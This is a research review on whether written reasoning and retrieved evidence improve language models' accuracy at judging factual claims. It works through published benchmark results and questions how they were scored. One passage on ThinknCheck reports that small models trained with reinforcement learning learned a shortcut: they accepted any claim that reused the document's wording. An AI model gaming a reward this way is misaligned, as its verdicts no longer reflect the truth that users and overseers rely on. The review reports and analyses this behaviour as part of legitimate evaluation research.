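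The test conditions were much less favorable to reasoning. The prompt asked the judge to explain only the segments with errors and to write nothing if all were correct. GPT-4 therefore had to flag a segment as a possible error before it could reason about it, and false segments that looked plausible were not checked in writing. Chen and colleagues also limited each reply to 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, including the final list. Answers had five segments on average, and those in writing and recommendation had almost twelve. Reworking a hard mathematics problem can easily take more than 75 words, which may be why reasoning did not help in mathematics. Because FELM tested short explanations of suspected errors, its results are weak evidence about the long reasoning texts of current models.

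The overall averages have the opposite bias and make documents look less useful than they were. The reasoning and mathematics domains had no references, so Chen and colleagues reused the scores without aids for those domains when they averaged the link and document conditions. The averages therefore include the gains from chain of thought in those domains but no gains from documents. In the three domains with references, the published figures imply an F1 of about 28 without aids, 34 with chain of thought, 44 with links and 50 with documents. Documents thus added more than three times as much as chain of thought in these three domains, but only twice as much in the overall averages.

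The paper's text and tables sometimes give different figures. The gain from documents is 6.4 points for ChatGPT and 5.5 for GPT-4 in the text, but 10.8 and 12.9 in the tables. The tables are more reliable, because GPT-4's overall scores there match the ones calculated from its domain scores.

### Planted errors in 2023 and 2026

FELM's natural errors were expensive to label. Planting errors is cheaper and allows much larger tests. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write false but plausible material for three tasks: answering questions, continuing a dialogue and summarising a news article. ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each item, then picked the more convincing one. This gave 10,000 items per task. For each item, the judge saw either the true or the false version at random, so guessing would score about 50%. A fourth set contained 5,000 of ChatGPT's ordinary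 replies to users. Human labellers judged that 19.5% of these had invented content.

ChatGPT was also the judge. The table shows its accuracy when it judged without help, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia, or with written reasoning.

| Task | Plain | With retrieved facts | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 62.6% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Dialogue | 72.4% | 73.8% | 71.4% |
| Summaries | 58.5% | – | 61.2% |
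| Replies to users | 86.2% | 90.7% | 86.5% |

Retrieved facts raised accuracy on questions by 14 points, while reasoning lowered it by 3. With 10,000 items, a 3-point drop is too large to be sampling noise. One question asked for the political party of the man who officially opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer was Conservative, and the planted one was Labour. Answering requires identifying the man and then his party, so a model that doesn't know who opened the building can't work out the answer by reasoning. According to the paper's abstract, adding reasoning steps can help models recognise invented content, but its results clearly support this only for summaries.

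ChatGPT missed 3,109 of the planted false answers to questions. If it saw about 5,000 of them, as the random draw implies, it passed around 62% of the false answers and wrongly flagged only about 13% of the correct ones. Like GPT-4 on FELM, it mainly failed by accepting plausible falsehoods. In dialogue the pattern reversed, and it accepted around 18% of planted errors but flagged 37% of correct replies. This may partly explain why extra facts helped so little there, since more grounds for rejection don't help a model that already flags too many correct replies. Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, that outside facts don't easily expose the kinds of error planted in the dialogues.

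The gain on replies to users is harder to interpret. A judge that accepted every reply would be right 80.5% of the time, and the paper reports ChatGPT's plain score on this set as 86.2% in one place and 79.4% in another. The benefit of retrieved facts could therefore be either 4.5 points or more than 11 points.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, also planted errors, but tested 14 much newer models. For the part of their benchmark, HaluCheck, that covers real subjects, they used language models to alter names, numbers and other details in Chinese and English texts from Wikipedia and public question sets. Each tested model says whether a text contains an error, marks the wrong words and corrects them. It may also answer "uncertain", which earns half a point, so a model that always did so would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 84% in Chinese and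 85% in English. GPT-5.4 scored 63% and 71%, and most of the others scored between 50% and 70%.

Qiu and colleagues tested the two aids on five models from Qwen3, an open family whose reasoning can be switched on or off. With reasoning on, the models were better on average at finding and correcting the altered words. For example, one model had missed the error in the statement that Samsung's television service ran on webOS. With reasoning on, its output included the facts that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen, and it caught the error.

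Web search improved detection, marking and correction, generally by more than reasoning did. The stronger Qwen3 models gained little from search, while the weaker ones gained more but could still trail the best models working without it. Retrieval also helped more than reasoning in the 2023 results. Reasoning had not helped ChatGPT on question answering in those results, but it did help these newer models. Training may have made reasoning more useful, though the two studies also used different texts and prompts. Finding evidence was also easy in HaluCheck, because Wikipedia contained the original, correct versions of many altered texts.

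Another part of HaluCheck contains encyclopedia-style descriptions of people, places and customs that don't exist. With reasoning, the Qwen3 models answered "uncertain" less often and called these descriptions false more often. Qiu and colleagues count this as higher recall and note that reasoning seems to make the models more confident.

It is hard to say whether this is an improvement, because every description in this part is invented and a judge that called everything false would have perfect recall. Changing a verdict from "uncertain" to "false" always gains half a point, and this part doesn't test whether the judge would also wrongly reject descriptions of real but obscure subjects. The main English results show that this recall can be misleading. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, had a recall of 95.9%, against 53.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini answered "uncertain" 93.2% of the time,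 and the scores imply that it accepted none of the inventions, while Qwen3-8B accepted about 3% of them. On texts about real subjects, Qwen3-8B scored 54%, close to chance.

The prompt makes the scores even harder to interpret. In one of its worked examples, an obscure novelist wins a regional prize, and the answer is "uncertain". A model that follows this example for unfamiliar names gets half credit for each invented subject. "Uncertain" may be the most useful reply for a fact-checker who needs to know when to look something up, and by that standard reasoning made the answers worse.

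### Whether the two gains add up

A developer who can afford both aids wants to know what they do together. This takes results from all four set-ups on the same claims. With $s$ for the score in each, the interaction is

$$I = s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{reasoning}} - s_{\text{documents}} + s_{\text{plain}}$$

If $I$ is zero, the gain from using both aids equals the sum of their separate gains. A negative value means that the aids overlap, for example because both correct the same mistakes. A positive value means that each aid makes the other more useful, as when a judge needs to reason about a passage to see that it settles the claim.

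GPT-4's balanced accuracy on FELM was 60.7 with neither aid, and 63.7 and 67.1 with one aid each. If the two gains added up, it would reach 70.1 with both, but Chen and colleagues report no condition that combines reasoning with documents, so the real figure is unknown. Li and colleagues don't report a combined condition for question answering or dialogue either. Qiu and colleagues found that search helped more than reasoning, but they don't say whether reasoning was on during their search tests, so their results can't show what either aid adds to the other.

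FELM shows that the gains can add up when each aid handles different claims. If GPT-4 had used reasoning for the word problems and mathematics, and documents for the other three domains, its overall F1 would have been about 51, calculated from the published figures, compared with 48.3 in the document condition. A developer can get this gain by choosing the right aid for each type of claim, without using both on the same segment.

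In the three domains that had references, reasoning had less to add. GPT-4 caught about 86 of the 515 errors without aids, 111 with reasoning and 202 with documents. If each aid kept the original 86, reasoning found 25 more and documents found 116 more. A judge that caught every error found with either aid would then catch between 202 and 227, depending on how many of the 25 were also among the 116. Reasoning about the documents could exceed 227 only by finding errors that neither aid exposed alone.

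Some evidence suggests that reasoning helps more when the judge has a source. In the summary task of Li and colleagues, the judge always had the news article, so the reasoning condition combined both aids. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2.7 points in that task but lowered it in the two tasks where the judge had no source. A positive interaction between the aids would produce this pattern, since a source gives the judge more to reason about. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't replace testing both aids on the same claims.

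*ReaRAG* (2025) compared two 9-billion-parameter models that both used retrieval, one trained on examples from a strong reasoning model and the other on examples from a weaker one. The models answered questions rather than judging claims. The model with stronger reasoning was 6 to 12 points more accurate on questions that required several connected facts, but only 3.5 points more accurate on questions that required one. So reasoning can improve accuracy beyond what retrieval provides, and it helps more when the answer is spread over several sources.

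Many tests of document checking don't require that kind of combination. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) classified the reasoning in about 24,000 written checks of claims against documents. By far the most common step was finding a passage that directly supported or contradicted the claim. Combining several pieces of information was much less common, and step-by-step checking was rare. So a small gain from combining the aids on one of these tests wouldn't rule out a larger gain on harder claims.

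*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested both aids on the same 300 statements with more recent models, though on an unusual task. The statements came from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts attach a confidence level to many of their statements. The models had to predict which of four levels the experts had chosen, so guessing would score 25%.

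With its reasoning budget set to zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted 41.7% of the levels correctly. Small budgets of 64 to 192 tokens raised this to 45.0% at best, a gain of ten statements out of 300, which could easily be chance. Accuracy fell to 35.7% with a budget of 768 tokens and was 41.7% again with the maximum of 24,576. With web search, the same model reached 88.3%, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 48.7% without search to 89.3% with it.

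Lacombe and colleagues conclude that the models are limited more by their access to evidence than by their reasoning. Their results with search support this only weakly, because the original reports print the confidence level in brackets after each statement, so a search that finds the statement also finds the answer and leaves the model nothing to judge. The experiment also has no result for search with reasoning switched off, so reasoning's contribution to the 88.3% is unknown. Even with that result, a second aid would have little room to improve a model that is already right on 88% of the statements.

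Documents can also disrupt reasoning that would have worked. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) tested models on problems under several conditions, including one that supplied only the concepts they needed. When the models received full documents, they often dropped a workable approach based on their own knowledge and then failed to build a reliable one from the evidence. Some cited a relevant-looking passage but then applied a generic method that didn't use it. If the same happened when a model judged a factual claim, a search would turn a correct closed-book verdict into a wrong one.

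A model can reason correctly from the right document and still give the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* describes a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to their country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours these contributions, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it gave "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check found no passage to back that verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

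## Experiments that vary only the reasoning

In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (2023), Guan, Dodge and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning by keeping the evidence the same in two conditions. They gave the March 2023 version of ChatGPT a claim and ten short passages retrieved from Wikipedia. In one condition the model gave its verdict immediately, and in the other it wrote an explanation first. The claims came from two test sets, FEVER and FM2. FEVER's writers altered sentences from Wikipedia, while FM2's were players trying to fool one another in a game.

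Reasoning lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 92.8% to 87.5% on FEVER and from 79.1% to 70.7% on FM2. Accuracy fell only on true claims. On FM2, ChatGPT accepted 75.2% of them without reasoning and 51.1% with it. The published figures imply that reasoning also led it to reject about 50 more false claims on FM2, along with about 160 more true ones. Reasoning therefore made ChatGPT stricter, as it did GPT-4 on FELM's writing and recommendation answers.

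Guan and colleagues attribute the drop to invented facts in the explanations, but another possible cause is their prompt, which contained two worked examples, while the direct prompt contained none. In one example, the claim is that the baseball player Willie Stargell lived with his father after his parents separated. The explanation given is that the passages don't mention this, so the claim is incorrect. A judge that copies this reasoning will reject true claims whenever the search has missed the evidence. The search missed more on FM2, where the drop was larger. The experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of that example.

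The result agrees with the review by Rahman and colleagues, which concluded that chain-of-thought prompting doesn't necessarily improve fact-checking. But ChatGPT in 2023 had no special training in reasoning, and later experiments show how much such training matters.

### Training a model to reason before its verdict

A model can follow an instruction to reason and still reason poorly. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a version of Google's open model Gemma 3 that has only one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model had to say whether a document supports a claim, and the test set was LLM-AggreFact, which combines about 29,300 document-claim pairs from earlier datasets.

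The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step reasoning and a verdict for 30,400 other pairs. For training, they kept the 24,100 whose verdict matched the dataset's label. They trained one copy of Gemma to write the reasoning followed by the verdict, and another to write only the verdict. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses and training favours the ones that earn the most reward. Responses earned reward for a correct verdict in the right format.

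| Version of the one-billion-parameter model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training, direct verdict | 55.7 |
| No extra training, chain-of-thought prompt | 51.4 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 57.5 |
| Trained on reasoning and verdicts | 78.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.6 |
| Trained on reasoning and verdicts, then reinforcement learning | 74.2 |

Prompting reduced the original model's performance almost to chance, while training it on written reasoning raised it above MiniCheck, a specialised checker seven times its size that scored 77.4. Rewarding correct verdicts did not work as well. Models trained that way increasingly accepted any claim that reused the document's wording, a shortcut that gives the right verdict fairly often.

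The 20.6-point gap between the two trained versions probably overstates how much reasoning adds to document checking. MiniCheck gives no explanations and scored almost as well as the reasoning version. AlignScore, a checker with about a third as many parameters as Gemma, also works without written reasoning and scored 70.4. The verdict-only model reached just 57.5 after training on 24,100 examples, so it looks badly trained. Its balanced accuracy on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, was 21.7, while guessing would give 50. Something other than missing reasoning must have gone wrong there; perhaps the scoring program couldn't read the model's output. The experiment is good evidence that written reasoning helps a very small model learn the task, but weaker evidence that the task requires reasoning.

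Two larger models gained less. *Verifying the Verifiers* lists scores for two open models on eleven datasets from the same benchmark, before and after further training in reasoning. Averaged over the datasets, the scores rose from 76.2 to 80.6 for Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and from 81.4 to 82.6 for Qwen2.5 (32 billion). Llama improved on ten datasets and Qwen on only five.

In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) gave models the harder task of naming the type of error in a text, such as a wrong name or a reversed cause and effect, or saying that there was none. With seven possible labels, guessing would score about 14. The prompt told each model to go through the text sentence by sentence, quote the evidence, explain any error and correct it. Adding a worked example of this format helped five of eight models and hurt three. GPT-4o's score rose from 60.5 to 64.7, for example,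 while GPT-5's fell from 49.1 to 46.4.

Training on 15,660 examples in the same format had a much larger effect. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 23.8 with the worked example to 90.9 after training. The same automatic process had planted the errors in the training and test texts, so this comparison favors the trained model. On six outside benchmarks, where models only had to judge whether the document supported the claim, its average macro-F1 rose from 62.4 to 77.5, well below the 85.9 that GPT-5 scored without such training.

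Bai and colleagues also trained versions that left out parts of the format. A version trained to give only the label scored 20.6. One that worked sentence by sentence and quoted evidence, but gave no explanations or corrections, scored 75.0. One that explained and corrected but quoted no evidence scored 69.9. Quoting the evidence therefore helped slightly more than explaining the error. In document checking, much of the benefit of "reasoning" may come from making the model find the relevant sentence before it gives a verdict.

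### Facts that reasoning recovers

A closed-book judge must rely on recall. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which reasoning models invented more facts than ordinary models. But comparing two separately trained models mixes the effect of reasoning with every other difference in their training, so turning reasoning on and off in the same model is a cleaner test. Most experiments that did this had models answer questions rather than judge claims.

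Gekhman and colleagues turned reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked 2,000 questions from two sets, most of which required a single fact, and sampled up to 100 answers to each. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one right answer for every model and both question sets, in some cases nearly doubling it. The difference often widened as the number of samples grew, whereas it should have shrunk if reasoning had only made likely answers likelier. Reasoning was therefore producing answers that the models almost never gave without it.

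To find out why, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On one question set, 20.6% of single answers were right without reasoning, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with ordinary reasoning. On the other set, the figures were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. A model performs computation for every token, so even empty text gives it more computation before it answers. This extra computation alone seems to explain most of the gain in single answers, although the filler never fully matched real reasoning over many samples.

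The content of the reasoning also mattered. The researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave it the rest with reasoning switched off. Over many samples, this recovered most of the gain from reasoning. For example, Gemini named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly. Given a list of the first nine kings from its own earlier reasoning, it correctly named Birendra.

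Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering let reasoning models produce 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–15% of facts they had not stored.

Recalled facts can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check every fact in Gemini's reasoning. On the first question set, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions account for part of this difference, because they lead to both false facts and wrong answers. A smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

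### Answers that reasoning overturns

Reasoning can raise a model's average accuracy and still turn many correct answers into wrong ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, tested five sizes of Qwen3 on questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA, with reasoning on and off, and tracked the results for each question. The table gives shares of all questions.

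| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Right both ways | Corrected by reasoning | Overturned by reasoning | Wrong both ways | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.3% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 63.0% | +6.9 points |
| 4 billion | 34.0% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 48.1% | +6.3 points |
| 8 billion | 44.7% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 36.1% | +4.2 points |
| 14 billion | 52.4% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 30.4% | +3.7 points |
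| 32 billion | 54.9% | 10.2% | 6.3% | 28.6% | +4.0 points |

The 8-billion-parameter model answered 52.2% of the questions correctly without reasoning and 56.4% with it. Reasoning corrected wrong answers on 11.74% of all questions but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 7.50%, for a net gain of 4.24 points. The new errors cancelled almost two thirds of the corrections. For example, the model correctly answered without reasoning that Australia administers Christmas Island, but with reasoning it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom".

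The figures for overturned answers probably exaggerate the harm. The models' answers involved some randomness, so two direct answers to the same question would also sometimes disagree. These chance changes inflate both the corrected and the overturned shares, but they affect the net change less.

The same figures show when reasoning stops being worthwhile. Let $a$ be the share of direct answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers that reasoning corrects, and $o$ the share of right answers that it overturns. The change in accuracy is

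$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,o$$

which is positive only if $a$ is below $c/(c+o)$. For the 8-billion-parameter model, $c$ is about 0.25 and $o$ about 0.14, so the break-even point is a direct accuracy of about 63%. For the largest model it is about 72%, because reasoning overturned a smaller share of its right answers. The same formula applies to verdicts. ChatGPT judged 92.8% of the FEVER claims correctly without reasoning. At that level, reasoning helps only if it corrects wrong verdicts at about thirteen times the rate at which it overturns right ones. Reasoning can easily lower accuracy on claims that a judge already finds easy, even if it seldom goes wrong.

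One remedy is to use reasoning only when it will help. Choosing perfectly between reasoning and answering directly would have given the 8-billion-parameter model an accuracy of 63.9%. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to make this choice from the question, but accuracy was 54.9%, lower than when the model always reasoned. Their own method raised accuracy to 58.0%. During training, it compares each reasoned answer with direct answers from the same model and gives less reward for reasoning where a direct answer would have been right.

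Reasoning may improve judgments of claims less than these question-answering studies suggest, because a claim already supplies a candidate answer. Davidson and colleagues tested such judgments by raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models from low to medium. GPT-5.4 leaned further towards accepting claims at every size, and its two smaller versions rejected fewer than half of the false ones. The larger Gemini models changed little, and the smallest accepted fewer true claims.

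Reasoning made GPT-5.4 more lenient but ChatGPT stricter. Their inputs may explain the difference. ChatGPT was given retrieved passages, and reasoning could lead it to treat any gap in them as grounds for rejecting the claim. GPT-5.4 was given only the claim, and reasoning from a claim alone may mostly bring up facts that fit it. Neither study tested this explanation, but the opposite results mean developers can't assume which kind of error reasoning will add.

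### Which claims benefit and how much reasoning they need

The effect also depends on the kind of question. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on simulated worlds in which a program can determine every right answer. In the first of these, the model reads a description of rooms on a grid, with objects, fires, floods and pressure plates, and then answers questions about it. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions about what the description directly stated, but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about the consequences of actions and events, such as which squares a flood would cover. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate likewise fell from 2.8% to 1.1% on the first kind of question and rose from 19.7% to 24.0% on the second.

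Liu and colleagues suggest that careful reading can answer a question about stated facts, while a prediction gives the model more chances to invent steps. Their other tests limit where this explanation applies. On questions about the results of chess moves, reasoning slightly reduced errors for both Claude models and cut them from 43% to 1% for GPT-5.5. On questions about long records of computer commands, reasoning improved Sonnet's answers in every category, including causes. The harm may therefore be specific to the grid world's invented rules and not extend to causal claims in general. Like the TriviaQA study, HalluWorld measures how well models answer questions, and they might behave differently when judging a proposed answer.

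Reasoning seems to help most with claims that combine several facts. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), switching from minimal to fuller reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy by 21.3% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and by 50.3% on FRAMES, whose questions require several steps. Gekhman and colleagues did not find a larger gain on the more complex questions in their version of SimpleQA, but that set contains few such questions.

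It is less clear whether reasoning helps with arithmetic. It helped on FELM's word problems, but Rao and colleagues' small checker was right on only 52.2% of claims that required a calculation from the document, where guessing would give 50%. Adding about 1,000 scientific and arithmetic examples to the checker's training data raised this to 61.0%.

Reasoning also does little to protect models from bad sources. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), putting impossible statistics in sources hardly reduced the sources' influence on three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B, whether reasoning was on or off. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), reasoning raised a Qwen model's accuracy by 9.9 points when the prompt contained no extra information, but by only 2 to 3 points when it contained misleading information. Reasoning lowered the accuracy of another model, Hunyuan, when the prompt contained two misleading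 items.

When the judge can't settle a claim, reasoning can also replace a sensible "I don't know" with a wrong answer. In one of the 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer more than 58% of the questions with reasoning off, and it gave more false answers with reasoning on. For some questions about HalluWorld's command records, the right answer was "cannot determine". GPT-5.5 did worse on these with reasoning effort set to low, medium or the highest setting than with no reasoning, and did best at high effort.

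These experiments suggest that reasoning helps with claims that combine several facts, depend on something the model has learned but doesn't readily recall, or require close reading of a supplied text. For close reading, a small model must first be trained to reason. Reasoning helps little with facts the model never learned, and it may help or hurt on claims the model already judges well without it.

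Reasoning of moderate length usually works best. Rao and colleagues sorted their checker's verdicts into ten groups by the length of the reasoning, and balanced accuracy was highest in the middle. The checker accepted too many claims that merely shared words with the document when its reasoning was very short, and rejected too many supported claims when it was very long. The researchers caution that length may not have caused this, since harder claims also lead to longer reasoning. The filler experiment avoids that problem because Gekhman and colleagues set the length themselves. On one question set, recall improved as the filler grew to about 2,000 tokens, then declined at 4,000 and beyond. But filler isn't real reasoning, so this result is only a rough guide to how long reasoning should be.

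Newer models respond differently to increased reasoning effort. On HalluWorld's command records, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose steadily from 79.2% without reasoning to 86.2% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5 gained 8.5 points at the lowest reasoning setting, and its score then fluctuated as effort increased. For a model like GPT-5.5, a low setting gives most of the benefit with much less computation.

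The text of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to whether it has reasoned enough. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) compared low and high effort on the same 1,000 scientific papers. High effort produced more references that the researchers could verify, and longer reasoning summaries that described more caution and checking. But at a given effort setting, summaries that described more caution and checking did not consistently come with better references.

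## Experiments that vary only the evidence

Researchers can also keep the model and its instructions the same and change only the evidence it reads. The model may see the claim alone, or the claim with the passage that settles it, the whole page around that passage, or search results that may not contain the passage. FELM's document condition tested one kind of evidence, chunks from pages that experts had already chosen. Comparing several kinds shows how much of retrieval's benefit remains when the evidence comes from a real search and is no longer ideal.

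### From one passage to ten pages

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese test set that measures reading a page separately from choosing among pages. They started with 85 questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Eleven language models supplied 170 answers, and one of those models split the answers into separate claims. The final test set contains 1,913 claims, including the false one that an ambulance call normally costs money.

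Three annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages from approved domains, which belong mainly to public bodies, companies, universities and news organisations. The list leaves out two fact-checking sites because their articles might give the judge the verdict. Each label holds for a stated date, since 46% of the questions have answers that can change. After setting aside opinions and other uncheckable claims, the researchers had 929 supported claims, 250 refuted ones and 559 that the pages didn't settle.

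They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and four open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Each model returned only a label. The table gives macro-F1 over the three labels for prompts without the date or the original question. Random guessing would score 0.313.

| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-5.1 | Llama-3.1-Swallow | Range across all six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.549 | 0.444 | 0.444–0.600 |
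| The deciding passage | 0.770 | 0.691 | 0.691–0.770 |
| The page around that passage | 0.701 | 0.569 | 0.569–0.718 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.700 | 0.458 | 0.458–0.705 |

The single page ran to at most 6,000 characters around the deciding passage. The extracts ran to at most 600 characters each, and one always contained the deciding passage. Both conditions involve similar amounts of text, so the difference between them mostly reflects the difficulty of choosing a source. The drop from passage to page reflects the difficulty of finding the relevant sentence in a longer text.

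GPT-5.1 lost 0.069 when it had to read and 0.001 when it had to choose. Llama-3.1-Swallow lost 0.122 and 0.111, so it did barely better with ten pages than with no evidence. The other three open models each lost about 0.05 when they had to choose, while Sonnet 5 lost 0.013, which is within chance variation.

This explains why the gap between the best and worst models triples, from 0.08 with the deciding passage to 0.25 with ten pages. Given the passage, a judge only has to compare two short texts, and small models do that almost as well as large ones. Given ten pages, a judge first has to find the page that bears on the claim. But the tripling depends heavily on Llama-3.1-Swallow, without which the gap grows only from 0.075 to 0.124. The gap also grows less, from 0.110 to 0.186, when the prompt states the date for which the claim should hold. The commercial models are clearly better at choosing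 sources, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

The gain from having any evidence is also hard to measure here, because of the 559 unsettled claims. Their label means that the ten pages didn't decide the claim, which a closed-book model can't determine. A model that correctly judges such a claim true from memory is marked wrong. The annotators also recorded no deciding passage for these claims, and Niwa and colleagues don't specify what the models saw in its place. If the space was empty, that revealed the label. GPT-5.1's rise from 0.549 to 0.770 may therefore overstate how much the passage helped it judge the other claims.

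More seriously, the open models' scores with the deciding passage roughly halved when the prompt also included the question and the full answer from which the claim came. LLM-jp-4's score, for example, fell from 0.741 to 0.370, and the share of claims it labelled "supported" rose from 54%, close to the true share of 53%, to 93%. This happened even though the prompt included instructions to judge only the claim and not to treat agreement with the answer as evidence. GPT-5.1's score fell much less, from 0.776 to 0.714, and Sonnet 5's hardly changed. Anyone using a small open model as a judge would do better to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, and leave the answer out.

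An average over all claims can also hide the errors that matter most to a reader. When given the full page, every model was less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side details. Sonnet 5, for example, judged 67% of the direct answers correctly and 77% of the side details.

### When the search finds nothing relevant

Every input in JSFactCheckBench includes the passage needed to judge the claim, but a real search may not find that passage. Retrieval can fail because the search finds nothing relevant or returns a misleading page, because the model misinterprets the right page, or because the evidence contradicts what the model learned in training.

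Irrelevant search results can make a model's judgments less accurate than having no evidence at all. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims investigated by fact-checking organisations. With the same prompt each time, the model judged 81.0% correctly from the claim alone and 87.3% with gold evidence, but only 38.1% with passages retrieved by a simple word-matching program. On 55 climate claims the differences were smaller, with 69.1% correct from the claim alone, 70.9% with gold evidence and 60.0% with retrieved passages.

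A loss of 27 claims out of 63 is far too large to be due to chance. But word matching is a crude way to find evidence, and commercial chatbots with live search have better tools. Opus's training data probably also included many of these published cases, so there were many correct verdicts that poor passages could turn into wrong ones.

Poor passages reduce a model's performance less when it already performs badly without them. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a language model judging biomedical claims scored a macro-F1 of 0.331 from the claim alone, 0.343 with text retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical papers, and 0.648 with gold evidence. Classifiers trained for the task started higher, at 0.547, and fell to 0.386 with the retrieved text.

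Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, tested how search results affect a model's judgments when it can decline to answer. They had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write news stories with planted errors, such as the wrong day for a tennis final, and extracted 697 claims by hand. GPT-4o then judged each claim, first without search results and then with up to five Google results found by using the claim as the query.

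| GPT-4o's verdicts | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 697 claims | 349 (50%) | 493 (71%) |
| Wrong, all 697 claims | 33 (5%) | 92 (13%) |
| No assessment, all 697 claims | 315 (45%) | 112 (16%) |
| Correct, 165 true claims | 143 (87%) | 112 (68%) |
| Wrongly accepted, 532 false claims | 29 (5%) | 68 (13%) |

With search, GPT-4o left almost two thirds fewer claims unassessed but gave nearly three times as many wrong verdicts. Answering more often explains only part of this increase, because the share of wrong verdicts among the claims it assessed also rose, from 9% to 16%. The harm was greatest for true claims, where search reduced the number of correct verdicts by 31. The share of false claims it accepted also more than doubled. One would expect this when the search query repeats the claim, but the study had no neutral queries for comparison.

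Yao and colleagues traced the 92 wrong verdicts to their causes. Irrelevant results accounted for 55, empty results for 10 and faulty reasoning for 27. So about 70% of the errors occurred when the search had returned nothing useful. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* similarly found that most errors in its harder test came from missing evidence.

Google returned nothing for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o gave a verdict on 74 of them and was right on 64. Yao and colleagues suggest that the prompt encouraged this. It introduced a list of related search results that was empty, which may have led the model to judge the claim false. That guess was usually right here because 76% of the claims were false, and labeling every claim false would have been more accurate than GPT-4o with search. On ordinary news, where most claims are true, the same guess would mislabel many true claims as false.

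In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested open models on 300 AVeriTeC claims, replacing the relevant evidence with passages that annotators had written for other claims on similar topics. The models should usually have declined to give a verdict. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model still gave verdicts on 43 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter one did so on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the official label, so the models were probably drawing on memory or on passages that happened to be useful.

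### When the source is misleading

A search can also return a page that is relevant but wrong. A judge then has to decide how much to trust it, and *Trust, but Don't Verify* examined how models make that decision. In each trial, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The model then gave its own estimate. The experimenters measured the influence of one source, an analyst, as

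$$\text{influence} = \frac{E - O}{A - O}$$

Here $E$ is the model's estimate, $A$ is the analyst's figure and $O$ is the average of the other sources. If the other sources average 80% and the analyst's figure is 50%, an estimate of 53% gives an influence of 0.9.

The experimenters changed only how the analyst presented the figure. In one version, the analyst described a sensible method and reported 75% retention among 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. That interval is impossible because a sample of 2,400 gives a margin of about 1.7 percentage points either way. A margin of 0.03 points would need about eight million accounts.

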